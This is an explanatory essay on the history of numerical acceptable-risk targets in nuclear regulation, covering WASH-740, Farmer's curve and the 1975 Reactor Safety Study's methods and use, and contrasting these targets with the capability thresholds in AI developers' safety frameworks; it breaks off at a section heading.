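# Quantified acceptable-risk targets in nuclear regulation and their absence from AI safety frameworks

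## Accepted risk, and how reactors were judged safe before 1975

A quantified acceptable-risk target is a numerical limit on how likely a given harm may be. Regulators in several dangerous industries publish such limits. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish policies on catastrophic risk, but most of those policies contain no such limit. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. The goals followed more than thirty years of argument over whether anyone could calculate the chance of a reactor disaster. For most of that time, the government licensed reactors without a numerical limit on risk.

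Engineers and regulators define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. They must state the probability per unit of time or use. Nuclear analysts use the reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year, so a fleet of 100 reactors adds 100 reactor-years every calendar year.

People often confuse risk estimates with risk tolerances when they ask whether a risk is acceptable. A risk estimate is a calculated or judged probability of a stated harm over a stated time, and it can be wrong. A risk tolerance is the most risk a decision-maker says it will accept, given as a probability and a severity. Evidence can inform that choice but cannot prove or refute it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a risk tolerance a "risk threshold" and collects examples from other industries. US aviation regulators want failures that would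 prevent a safe landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

The third thing is the decision rule, which turns an estimate and a tolerance into a yes or a no. Under a strict rule, the regulator refuses the licence whenever the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Under a looser one, the regulator weighs that comparison alongside other considerations. A regulator can also use the tolerance in advance to work out what safety equipment to require, and afterwards check only the equipment. Two regulators with the same tolerance can disagree about the same plant if one compares the tolerance with the best estimate and the other compares it with the pessimistic end of the range. And if a plant's estimated risk falls in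 the wide gap between the two British figures, the regulator needs more than the numbers to reach a decision.

Under any rule, some risk remains after the safeguards are in place, and whoever lets the plant run accepts it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases an AI model likewise "necessarily" accepts some level of risk, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, whether or not anyone at the company has written the figure down.

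An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. A threshold might be the point at which a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Such a threshold describes the model's abilities but not the probability of an attack, with or without working safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The wording let them define those thresholds by capabilities, by risk estimates or in other ways. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly chosen capabilities, and thought it unclear whether these thresholds kept risk acceptably low.

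### Licensing without a number

US reactor regulation also began with requirements for the reactor but no stated probability of an accident. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress left the AEC to give the phrase practical meaning, and the equivalent standard in use was "no undue risk", according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In a 1956 letter to Congress, the AEC said public safety depended on engineers recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, reducing the probability of such accidents to an unquantified "acceptable minimum", and using containment and isolation to protect people if one happened anyway.

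In practice, safety analysis started from design-basis accidents, which a plant had to be able to withstand. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the designer listed "credible" events that could damage the fuel and release radiation, such as a loss of outside electricity or a major break in the cooling system. This list determined what safety features the plant needed. A meteor strike was possible but not credible, so designers did not have to account for it. Engineers therefore used "credible" in place of a probability, and relied on judgement to decide which events were likely enough to count.

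Two further practices made up for what the list might miss. In what engineers call conservative or deterministic design, analysts assumed the worst at each step of a design-basis accident, expecting a real one to be milder. Designers also used defence in depth, putting several barriers between the fuel and the public (a shutdown system, emergency cooling, a containment building, distance from towns) so that no single failure would be enough to cause harm.

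The rules did set numerical limits, on distance and radiation dose. In the late 1940s the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Reactor Safeguards Committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed keeping people out of a circle around each reactor. The circle's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, the radius was 5 miles (0.01 × √250,000). The circles around Hanford's reactors extended past the edge of the site. Later siting criteria, in the NRC's files, assumed a given release of radioactive material and capped the dose to a person at the outer boundary of a thinly populated zone at 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. Both rules limit how bad an assumed accident may be, but not how often one may happen.

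Regulators thus did not measure the residual risk they were accepting. According to the NRC history, they did not directly address how safe was safe enough because methods and operating experience were too limited for quantitative estimates. McCullough, Mills and Teller gave much the same reason in an early paper. They wrote that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, so there were almost no statistics to work from, and that settling on an acceptable risk would take a certain amount of judgement. The lack of data explains why there was no estimate. Setting a tolerable level of risk does not require accident statistics, but without an estimate the AEC could not have shown that any plant met that level.

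### WASH-740 and the update nobody published

The gap became a public problem in 1957. Congress was considering a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a report called WASH-740. They assumed that a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat suddenly lost its coolant and that its emergency cooling and containment both failed. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, they estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

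The AEC polled experts to estimate the probability. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian Wellock (2021), recounts that the AEC reported a chance in the range of one in a million (10⁻⁶) per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". According to Bartel, some of the experts refused to name any figure because doing so would support the idea that such a figure could exist.

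WASH-740 thus gave a definite severity for the accident but little information about its probability, and how alarming the report should be depends on both. An accident that kills 3,400 people causes an average of 0.0034 deaths per reactor-year if its probability is 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and 3.4 if its probability is 10⁻³. Opponents of nuclear power used the severity, and Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument from critics.

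In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping for better news. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give worse results. The new estimates were indeed worse, at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC then tried to estimate the probability of such an accident.

Wellock describes two estimates of how often a reactor would have a major accident. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, worked from the small operating record and could conclude only that major accidents would happen at most once in every 500 years of reactor operation. A record that short cannot support a much lower upper bound, however safe the reactors are. The bound was still not reassuring, because it allowed for two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second estimate combined judgement,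 failure data and diagrams of plant systems, and put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. That range runs from one accident in 100 million years of operation to one in 10 quadrillion years, which is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The lowest figure is smaller than the contractor's bound by a factor of 20 trillion.

Very small probability estimates usually come from multiplying larger probabilities. Suppose a plant has two pumps and each fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. Now suppose that one failure in ten is a common-cause failure, meaning that it comes from something the pumps share, such as a mechanic who serviced both wrongly. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, which is 100 times as often. Bartel reports that the AEC blamed much of the error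 on its inability to estimate common-cause failures. Regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

### One in a million

The figure that experts offered in 1957 had already come up in 1950, when the Reactor Safeguards Committee, worried about Hanford, remarked that its concern would lift if someone could show that the chance of a reactor disaster was only one in a million. General Electric (GE), which ran the site, tried to show this. A 1953 memorandum by its chief statistician there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, finding the probability of each, and combining them. The idea was sound and later became standard, but GE gave up on producing realistic figures after eight months. Its staff could not think of all the paths to failure, their data did not suit the method, and, as Bartel notes, its statisticians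 were unfamiliar with reactors and its engineers with statistics.

The experts polled in 1957 gave one in a million as an estimate, but nobody had shown it to be correct. In 1973 AEC staff proposed the same number as a ceiling on the frequency of serious accidents. In May of that year Norman Rasmussen, the engineering professor the AEC had hired to calculate the probability properly, gave the commissioners the same figure, 10⁻⁶, as a rough early estimate for a core melt with serious health consequences. Wellock calls it "more judgment than method". The number had been used as a hope, a finding and a limit although nobody had worked it out, and its familiarity in one role seems to have given it authority in the others.

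Until 1966, regulators relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the reactor. That year, while reviewing two large new plants, experts recognised that a melted core might breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that reactor safety "became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'" He saw that the industry could no longer claim that a disaster of the WASH-740 kind was impossible and had to argue instead that it was too improbable to matter.

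A dispute over emergency shutdown showed how little anyone could rely on the estimated probabilities. Operators stop a reactor quickly by inserting its control rods, which is called a scram. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, asked what would happen if a scram failed after an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. Such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler estimated that about one scram in a thousand would fail. At those rates, 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure a year. Epler's estimate allowed for a single fault disabling several components at once, as had happened at a West German reactor where a common defect disabled the scram relays.

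GE put the odds at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about one in 400 trillion. The AEC staff's figure for the unreliability of scram systems was 10⁻³, about 400 billion times higher. Five independent failures, each with a probability of one in a thousand, have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵, but this calculation is invalid if a single manufacturing fault can cause all five. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's number "nonsense" and told superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Estimates by American, Canadian and British experts ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. All four US reactor manufacturers nonetheless maintained that the event was not credible, which under the design-basis approach would have excused them from designing for it.

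The argument led the staff to write down a tolerance for the first time, though informally. It was 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a major accident from any cause and 10⁻⁷ for any single scenario. Nobody could check whether a plant met it, since even 1,000 reactors would average only one 10⁻⁷ event in 10,000 years. J. Bowen, who proposed a British risk limit in 1975, observed that even after a disaster it would be hard to tell bad luck from an analysis that had badly underestimated the risk. NRC staff later described a 10⁻⁶ target for failed shutdowns as an "aiming point" rather than a number that each design had to demonstrate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* harshly criticizes this period, in which the staff loosened the target from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and still had no objective way to measure performance against it. The issue stayed open for about 15 years,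 until the NRC settled it with a rule.

### Farmer's curve and Starr's question

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority thought the practice of choosing design-basis accidents was arbitrary, because it gave full weight to accidents on the list and ignored all others. In 1967 he proposed judging a reactor by a spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequence. He measured consequence by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released, in curies, a unit of radioactivity. Farmer drew a line on a chart of frequency against release, and an accident was acceptable if its estimated frequency lay below the line for a release of that size.

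The slope of the line is a value judgement that cannot be settled by measuring reactors. Griesmeyer and Okrent (1981), in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, give it as −1.5 on logarithmic scales. A release ten times larger must then be about 32 times rarer (10 to the power 1.5), so its contribution to total risk, frequency multiplied by release, is about a third as large. Farmer made the line this steep because he believed the public minds one large accident more than many small ones adding up to the same harm. Later British papers used a slope of −1, under which a release ten times larger must be ten times rarer, and accidents of every size are allowed to contribute equally to total risk. Farmer also suggested an overall criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year.

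The line has a practical weakness because it limits curies without accounting for who lives nearby. The same release does far more harm beside a city than in open country, so the risk to any person still has to be worked out site by site.

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to extend the idea of a tolerance from Farmer's reactors to technology in general. In 1969 Starr asked "How safe is safe enough?" and proposed to answer by looking at the risks society already tolerated. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* assumes that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, a regulator can infer what people accept from accident and disease statistics. Starr calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology, and saw public fear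 of it as "irrational anxiety" that over-cautious nuclear experts had helped to create.

Griesmeyer and Okrent write that this method makes two assumptions, neither of which is generally valid. It assumes that people accepted the risks they lived with in the past and will accept similar ones in future, and that they were well informed about those risks. A death rate also reflects how cheaply someone could have reduced it, and how much political power the people who gained from the activity had compared with those who bore the danger. High mortality in an old industry may show only that the victims had no say. They doubt that the question has a single answer, since what is acceptable depends on the benefits and the alternatives.

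A more immediate difficulty with Starr's comparison was that the death rates for cars and aeroplanes came from counting deaths, and there was nothing comparable to count for reactor disasters. Farmer's line had the same problem, because it needed an estimated frequency for each accident. Hanauer explained why these frequencies were hard to estimate. The AEC could not yet be confident that analysts had considered every way a reactor could fail, that their models matched the failures that would occur, or that they had adequate data on how often components broke.

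## How the 1975 Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a meltdown

Despite these doubts, Hanauer met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan a study that would estimate the probability of reactor accidents. According to Wellock, Rasmussen warned of "a significant lack of precision" in the result, and Hanauer accepted that the team might have to "learn by trying". The AEC went ahead because a study of consequences alone would have repeated WASH-740. The team circulated a draft in August 1974. Congress then broke up the AEC and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate reactors, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400).

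The team estimated that the study took 60 people, three years and about $4 million. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, gives the cost as $3 million. The 1975 study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant. In a PRA, analysts list the ways a system can fail, then multiply and add their probabilities to estimate the overall risk.

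Rasmussen's team modelled two plants in detail. Surry 1 in Virginia is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a separate steam circuit. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling water reactor, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating, and the team used the two to represent the 100 plants it expected the United States to have by about 1980.

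### Event trees

A plant can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. The fuel needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating it. The Reactor Safety Study therefore looked for initiating events, the breakdowns that could leave the fuel without enough cooling. Some were loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe or vessel breaks and water escapes. The rest were transients, which are disturbances that require a shutdown, such as a loss of outside electricity. The study estimated that a plant would have about ten transients a year. It estimated that a break equivalent to a hole half an inch to two inches wide would happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, and a break wider than six inches once in 10,000.

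The analysts drew an event tree for each initiating event. They listed the safety systems in the order the plant would need them and split the tree at each one into a success branch and a failure branch. In the study's simplified example, a large pipe breaks and the outcome depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. Each of these four systems can work or fail, which gives 16 paths (2⁴). About half of these are impossible because the other systems cannot run without electricity, so the analysts removed them. Each remaining path is an accident sequence. Its probability is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path.

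If a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (10⁻³) and emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it (10⁻²), the core melts from this cause once in 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵). The analyst then multiplies by the chance that the containment fails in a particular way to find how often a given radioactive release follows.

The method treated every system as either working or failed. When the team could not tell whether a partly working system would be enough, it counted the system as failed. It also assumed that a core melted completely or not at all. Both simplifications raised the estimated risk. The team tried to remove them from the accident sequences that contributed most to the risk.

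### Fault trees and shared failures

Whole safety systems had failed too rarely for the team to take the 10⁻² in this example from past records. The team calculated most such figures with fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The analyst starts with the failure of the system and works backwards through its possible causes until reaching parts or actions with known failure rates, such as a pump, a valve or an operator's action. The analyst adds the probabilities of causes that could each produce the failure alone, and multiplies the probabilities of causes that must occur together.

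The Reactor Safety Study uses the loss of electric power to the safety equipment as an example. Power is lost if either the main alternating current or the direct current that controls it fails. If each fails with probability 0.001, the analyst adds the two to get a probability of about 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities.

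Common-cause failures, which had spoiled the AEC's unpublished estimates in the 1960s, can change the small-break result too. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and each fails once in 100 demands. Both fail together once in 10,000 demands if the failures are independent, but about once in 1,000 if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both. An operator also has to reset valves by hand partway through the accident, and gets it wrong nine times in 1,000. Either problem stops the cooling, so the analyst adds 0.001 and 0.009 to get 0.01, the one in 100 used above. Counting only independent pump failures would put the chance of this meltdown at 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, 100 times too low.

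The team looked for shared failures, which it called "common mode" failures, at every stage. It checked whether one system's failure would disable another, whether the same person maintained several components, and whether the accident itself would damage the equipment meant to control it. The team found one of the worst accident sequences at Surry this way. Two one-way valves in a row kept reactor water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of a cooling system built for 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody would know, and the plant could run for a long time with only the other holding back the water. If that one then broke, the water would almost certainly burst the weaker system, disabling part of the emergency cooling and letting radioactivity escape through a building outside the containment. The team estimated the chance of this sequence at about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and calculated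 that testing the valves every month would make it about 20 times less likely.

The team sometimes could not determine how far failures depended on each other. For example, it assumed that an earthquake of the size plants were designed to survive had a one in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system. A meltdown generally required losing two. The chance of losing both is one in a million if the failures are independent and one in 1,000 if they always happen together. Lacking better evidence, the team chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 3 × 10⁻⁵, and allowed a factor of 30 either way. That allowance covers the full range between the two assumptions, so the calculation gave no information about which was closer to the truth.

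### The failure data

US commercial reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, too few to supply most of the failure rates. The team took most of its data from other industries, chiefly fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, and had reliability specialists raise the rates for parts that would face radiation or hot steam in an accident. The uncertainty range for most rates spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and for a few it spanned a factor of 1,000.

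The team used a Monte Carlo calculation to see how much the uncertainty about each component affected the result. A computer picked a value at random from each component's range, calculated the failure probability of the whole system, and repeated this many times. This produced a spread of results, and the team used the median as its estimate. Most safety systems had an estimated failure probability between one in 10,000 and one in 100. In roughly half of them, human error or time out of service for testing and maintenance contributed substantially.

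Rasmussen's team also compared its calculated failure rates for systems with measured rates where these existed, and reported a close match. This is evidence for the fault trees, but not for the estimates of complete accident sequences, since none had ever happened.

### From the core to the public

The event trees produced about 1,000 sequences that ended in a melted core. For Surry, the team sorted them into 38 cases and used a computer program to calculate how much radioactive material would escape in each after sprays, filters and surfaces inside the building had caught some of it. The team then grouped the results into nine release categories for Surry and five for Peach Bottom. In the worst category, molten fuel falls into water and causes a steam explosion that breaks open the containment. In the mildest category with a melted core at Surry, the fuel melts through the floor and the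 soil traps most of the radioactive material it releases.

The probability of each category is the sum of the probabilities of its sequences. Because a sequence might belong one category higher or lower, the team also added a tenth of each category's probability to its neighbours. This raised the probability of Surry's sixth category from below 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from a neighbouring category.

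The team next modelled where the radioactivity would go. It drew 90 weather samples from a year of hourly records at six typical sites. It then used census data to count the people living in each direction from the 68 sites of the 100 existing and planned reactors. It assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, at speeds based on real evacuations from other kinds of accident. For those still exposed, it converted radiation dose into a chance of death within a year. A whole-body dose of 320 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill one person in 10,000, 510 rads would kill half, and 750 rads would kill nearly everyone.

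The team then calculated the probability of each outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the release, the weather, and the population in the wind's path. It did this for 140,000 combinations. Adding up the probabilities of all combinations with at least a given number of deaths, for a range of death tolls, gives a frequency curve of the kind Farmer had wanted.

### What the numbers were

The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The final report put it at one in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵), or one in 200 a year for a fleet of 100 reactors. It estimated that accidents causing many deaths were much less likely. The table counts only early deaths, meaning those within about a year of the accident.

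| Outcome | Chance per reactor-year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3,300 early deaths (largest calculated) | about 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10 million |

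The team also calculated that an accident at the one-in-a-billion level would cause 45,000 early illnesses, $14 billion in property damage, and 1,500 cancer deaths a year from about 10 to 40 years after the accident. That adds up to roughly 45,000 cancer deaths, far more than the 3,300 deaths in the table.

Only about one core melt in 170 would cause more than ten early deaths. In around two-thirds of melts at Surry, the fuel would melt through the containment floor, releasing about 0.002% of the core's iodine, compared with 70% in the two worst categories of accident. Peach Bottom's smaller containment would usually rupture in a melt, but melts there were estimated to be less frequent. A disaster at either plant would also require bad weather and a wind blowing towards a crowded area.

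The estimated frequency of core melts, one in 20,000, surprised even the people who had calculated it. It was 50 times the figure of one in a million that reactor experts had repeated since 1950. Wellock writes that the draft "broke the spell" of that number. In 1973 Rasmussen himself had guessed one in a million, based on the chance that the reactor vessel would burst. The finished study estimated that chance at 10⁻⁷ per year, and it would have had to be at least 100 times higher to matter.

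Small pipe breaks contributed more to the chance of a meltdown than large ones. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that at Surry, breaks of two inches or less would lead to a melt about 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. Breaks wider than six inches, which had dominated safety design, contributed only about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Small breaks were ten times as frequent, and the high-pressure pumps needed to deal with them were not much more reliable than the pumps for large ones. Once the emergency system had injected its first supply of water, operators had to realign it to keep the water circulating, and the team's failure estimate for this stage depended largely on the chance that they would make a mistake. A small loss of coolant and operator error combined in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

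Peach Bottom's risk came mostly from transients. The team estimated that the systems for removing decay heat would fail 1.6 times in a million shutdowns, which at ten shutdowns a year gives a melt frequency of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Designers who concentrated on the most violent accident they could imagine had no reason to notice this risk, because neither a routine shutdown nor such a reliable system looks dangerous by itself.

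Whether these plants met the AEC staff's informal tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for a major accident depends on what counts as major. If any core melt counts, their estimated risk was 50 times the tolerance. If only accidents that kill ten or more people within a year count, the estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁷, about a third of the tolerance. The team took no position on what risk was acceptable and wrote that "a broader segment of society" should decide.

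### How sure the team was, and what the AEC's staff thought

For early deaths, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report gives an uncertainty of a factor of five either way on probability and a factor of four either way on the number killed. The largest accident might therefore have a probability anywhere from one in 5 billion to one in 200 million, and kill between about 800 and 13,000 people. As a rough check, the team noted that commercial and military reactors had together run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without a nuclear accident affecting the public, which suggested a core-melt frequency below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. This is weak support for the estimate of one in 20,000, because even with a true frequency of one in 2,000, the chance of such a clean record would have been better than one in three.

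The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) had already questioned the uncertainty figures in a technical review of the draft, completed in November 1974. They called the work "a significant breakthrough" and agreed that the risk was very low, but objected that the team had published an uncertainty for its final results "without any calculational basis being given". The team had calculated the uncertainty for accident sequences, but had made little systematic attempt to do the same for the behaviour of molten fuel, the releases or the health effects. The staff also thought that using medians instead of means had made the probabilities too low by about a factor of two.

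The staff more often thought the team's individual numbers were too pessimistic. They judged the pipe-break frequencies to be at least 10 and perhaps 100 times too high, because the data came partly from oil refineries and chemical plants, where pipes are inspected less than in nuclear plants. For the paired valves at Surry, the team lacked data on valves sticking open, so it used the rate at which valves leak, which is a much more common fault. The final report still kept both the one-in-10,000 figure for large pipe breaks and the 4 × 10⁻⁶ figure for the valves.

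The team and the staff reached estimates ten times apart for Surry's backup feedwater system because they judged human error differently. The system had three pumps, each with two hand-operated valves, and it would fail if workers left all the valves shut after the monthly tests. Both sides assumed a one-in-100 chance that a worker would leave the first pair shut and a one-in-three chance that an inspector would miss the mistake. The team's estimate for the whole system was 3 × 10⁻⁵. The staff assumed that a worker who had made the mistake once had a one-in-ten chance of repeating it on the second pump, which was similar. They put the chance back at one in 100 for the third pump, which looked different and had its own test procedure. Their estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁶ (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 3). Neither side cited a record of workers making this series of mistakes.

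Some of the staff's other criticisms suggested that the draft had underestimated the risk. They thought the team had mishandled design and manufacturing errors that disable several identical parts at once, and that its figure for scram failures was therefore too low. GE's scram estimate had the same weakness. The staff thought the draft might also understate the consequences of some accidents, because it left out the possibility of an explosion scattering plutonium and other materials that do not easily vaporise. They found the treatment of earthquakes "too shallow" to support the conclusion that earthquakes hardly mattered. They also asked whether a fire in a cable room could disable many systems at once.

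A large cable fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama before the final report was finished. The team analysed it and estimated that such fires would cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, which is a fifth of the total from everything else. It left the total unchanged because it judged that the addition fell within the existing uncertainty. The final report also included the new earthquake calculation, which gave a core-melt frequency of about 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. The team left sabotage out of the total because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. It received about 90 letters commenting on the draft and published its replies as an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

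The staff's broadest reservation was that any PRA result is "only as good as human imagination has permitted", because analysts can include only the accidents they think of. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove its list was complete, but thought its systematic search made a serious omission unlikely.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a later report for the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high and that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Analysts at Science Applications, a firm that had worked on the original study, wrote the report.

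## How the study was used to reassure, and why the regulator withdrew its summary

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hoped Rasmussen's study would counter WASH-740, whose figure of 3,400 deaths critics had been quoting since 1957. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the older report an "albatross around our necks". Wellock draws on a notebook of the internal debate kept by Tom Murley, an AEC staff member. According to Murley, the agency's general manager thought the new study would "bury WASH-740". James Schlesinger, then the chairman, told industry leaders that it would put the older report into perspective for the public.

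Outsiders were also pressing the AEC to justify its claims. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. A 1970 law required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their projects in impact statements. The AEC left out the worst reactor accidents, which it called Class 9, because it judged their probability to be 10⁻⁸, too low to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than judgement to support that figure. In March 1973 officials from the President's Council on Environmental Quality complained that the AEC was calling these accidents incredible and "should tell the world why they think so". Rasmussen's team later estimated the probability of a core melt of any kind to be 5,000 times higher than 10⁻⁸, although it expected most core melts to harm few people.

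The AEC gave Congress another reason for the study in August 1972, when its chairman wrote that the work would provide a basis for recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limited how much nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the study day to day, had a more technical aim. He thought risk assessment could help regulators settle difficult questions such as how to deal with failed scrams.

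Commissioner James Ramey feared that the study would backfire, as the update had, and joked about opposing it if it showed the loss of "just one human life". He relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen presented a rough calculation in which the worst accident would cause 1,400 early deaths and happen once in 10 billion years. By then a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups had threatened to sue for the update's release, and the AEC had decided to release it, including its estimate of 45,000 deaths. In September Rasmussen told a congressional hearing that WASH-740's figures were "far from reality" and that the new report would probably be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC also began adding a sentence to its environmental statements saying that the study would address the probability of Class 9 accidents.

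Rasmussen made this prediction almost a year before the team had a draft. The prediction shows what the AEC expected, but it is poor evidence that the team distorted its results, because the draft put the chance of a core melt far above the figure Rasmussen had given the commissioners. Henry Kendall, a physicist and founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, was one of the study's harshest critics, but he said on television in 1979 that it was not dishonest.

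### Air crashes, dam failures and meteors

Ramey had also seen that the study could help with public relations. He had a section added to the study's plan that compared nuclear risks with those of other technologies, much as Starr had done. AEC staff explained that people accepted risks every day when they used cars, aeroplanes, subways and elevators, and that the section would put nuclear risks in that context. According to Wellock, the section became the final report's executive summary.

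The summary's best-known charts plotted how often various events killed a given number of people. One compared 100 reactors with air crashes, fires and dam failures, and another compared them with hurricanes, earthquakes and meteors. The reactor curve was far below all the others except the meteor curve, which was comparable. Meteors had about a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people or more.

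When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study on 30 October 1975, it repeated the comparisons in its press release. It said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

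These comparisons made it easy to mistake an estimate of risk for a judgement that the risk was acceptable. Rasmussen's team had written that society should decide how much risk to accept, and neither the AEC nor the NRC had published a level of risk it would accept. A reader who saw reactors plotted next to meteors could reasonably conclude that the decision was easy. In 1978 the NRC's own review group found that the summary and two chapters of the main report presented the results in a way that suggested the risks were acceptable.

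### Congress, the courts and the public

The study came out as Congress was deciding whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. At a meeting on how the NRC had used the study, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky recalled a legislative deadline in early November 1975 and had "no question" that the agency had tied the study's schedule to it (NRC, 1978). Rasmussen testified to Congress. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, later complained that supporters had used the study improperly to help pass the extension.

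Because of the hurry, the NRC's staff had little time to check the final report. A small group read parts of it in two weeks while the printers were already preparing it. They did not have the executive summary or the details of the model that calculated deaths and injuries. In draft findings dated 28 October, they nevertheless concluded that the study had achieved a realistic assessment of risk "as reasonably as possible". The NRC issued its press release two days later.

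Staff then used the results to answer public comments on environmental statements, often replying that the risks of reactor accidents were low compared with those of meteorites, plane crashes and other hazards. One official letter described the executive summary as a fair and accurate account of the full study in lay terms. In another, the NRC treated the study as confirmation that plants meeting its regulations were safe. Staff also cited the study in 1976 in testimony for a court case over whether the Price-Anderson Act was constitutional. The Supreme Court eventually upheld the Act, though a senior NRC official said the Court's decision had not rested on the study's numbers alone.

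The NRC's staff said they had used the study in licensing decisions only to supplement other evidence. John Taylor, who ran the reactor division at Westinghouse, said his industry had not relaxed its designs either, although it could have if it had taken the estimates literally. The study therefore had a larger role in persuading people that reactors were safe than in deciding how to build them.

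The numbers also lost precision as people repeated them. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, broadcast on public television on 23 January 1979, described the study as a major reference point for the nuclear industry. Co-host Jim Lehrer summarised the study's main finding as a chance of "a serious nuclear accident" about equal to that of a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years. The one-in-a-million figure was the study's estimate for an accident causing at least 1,000 early deaths in a fleet of 100 reactors. Its estimate for a core melt in the same fleet, which most people would also call serious, was one in 200 per year, 5,000 times as high.

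### The criticisms and the replies

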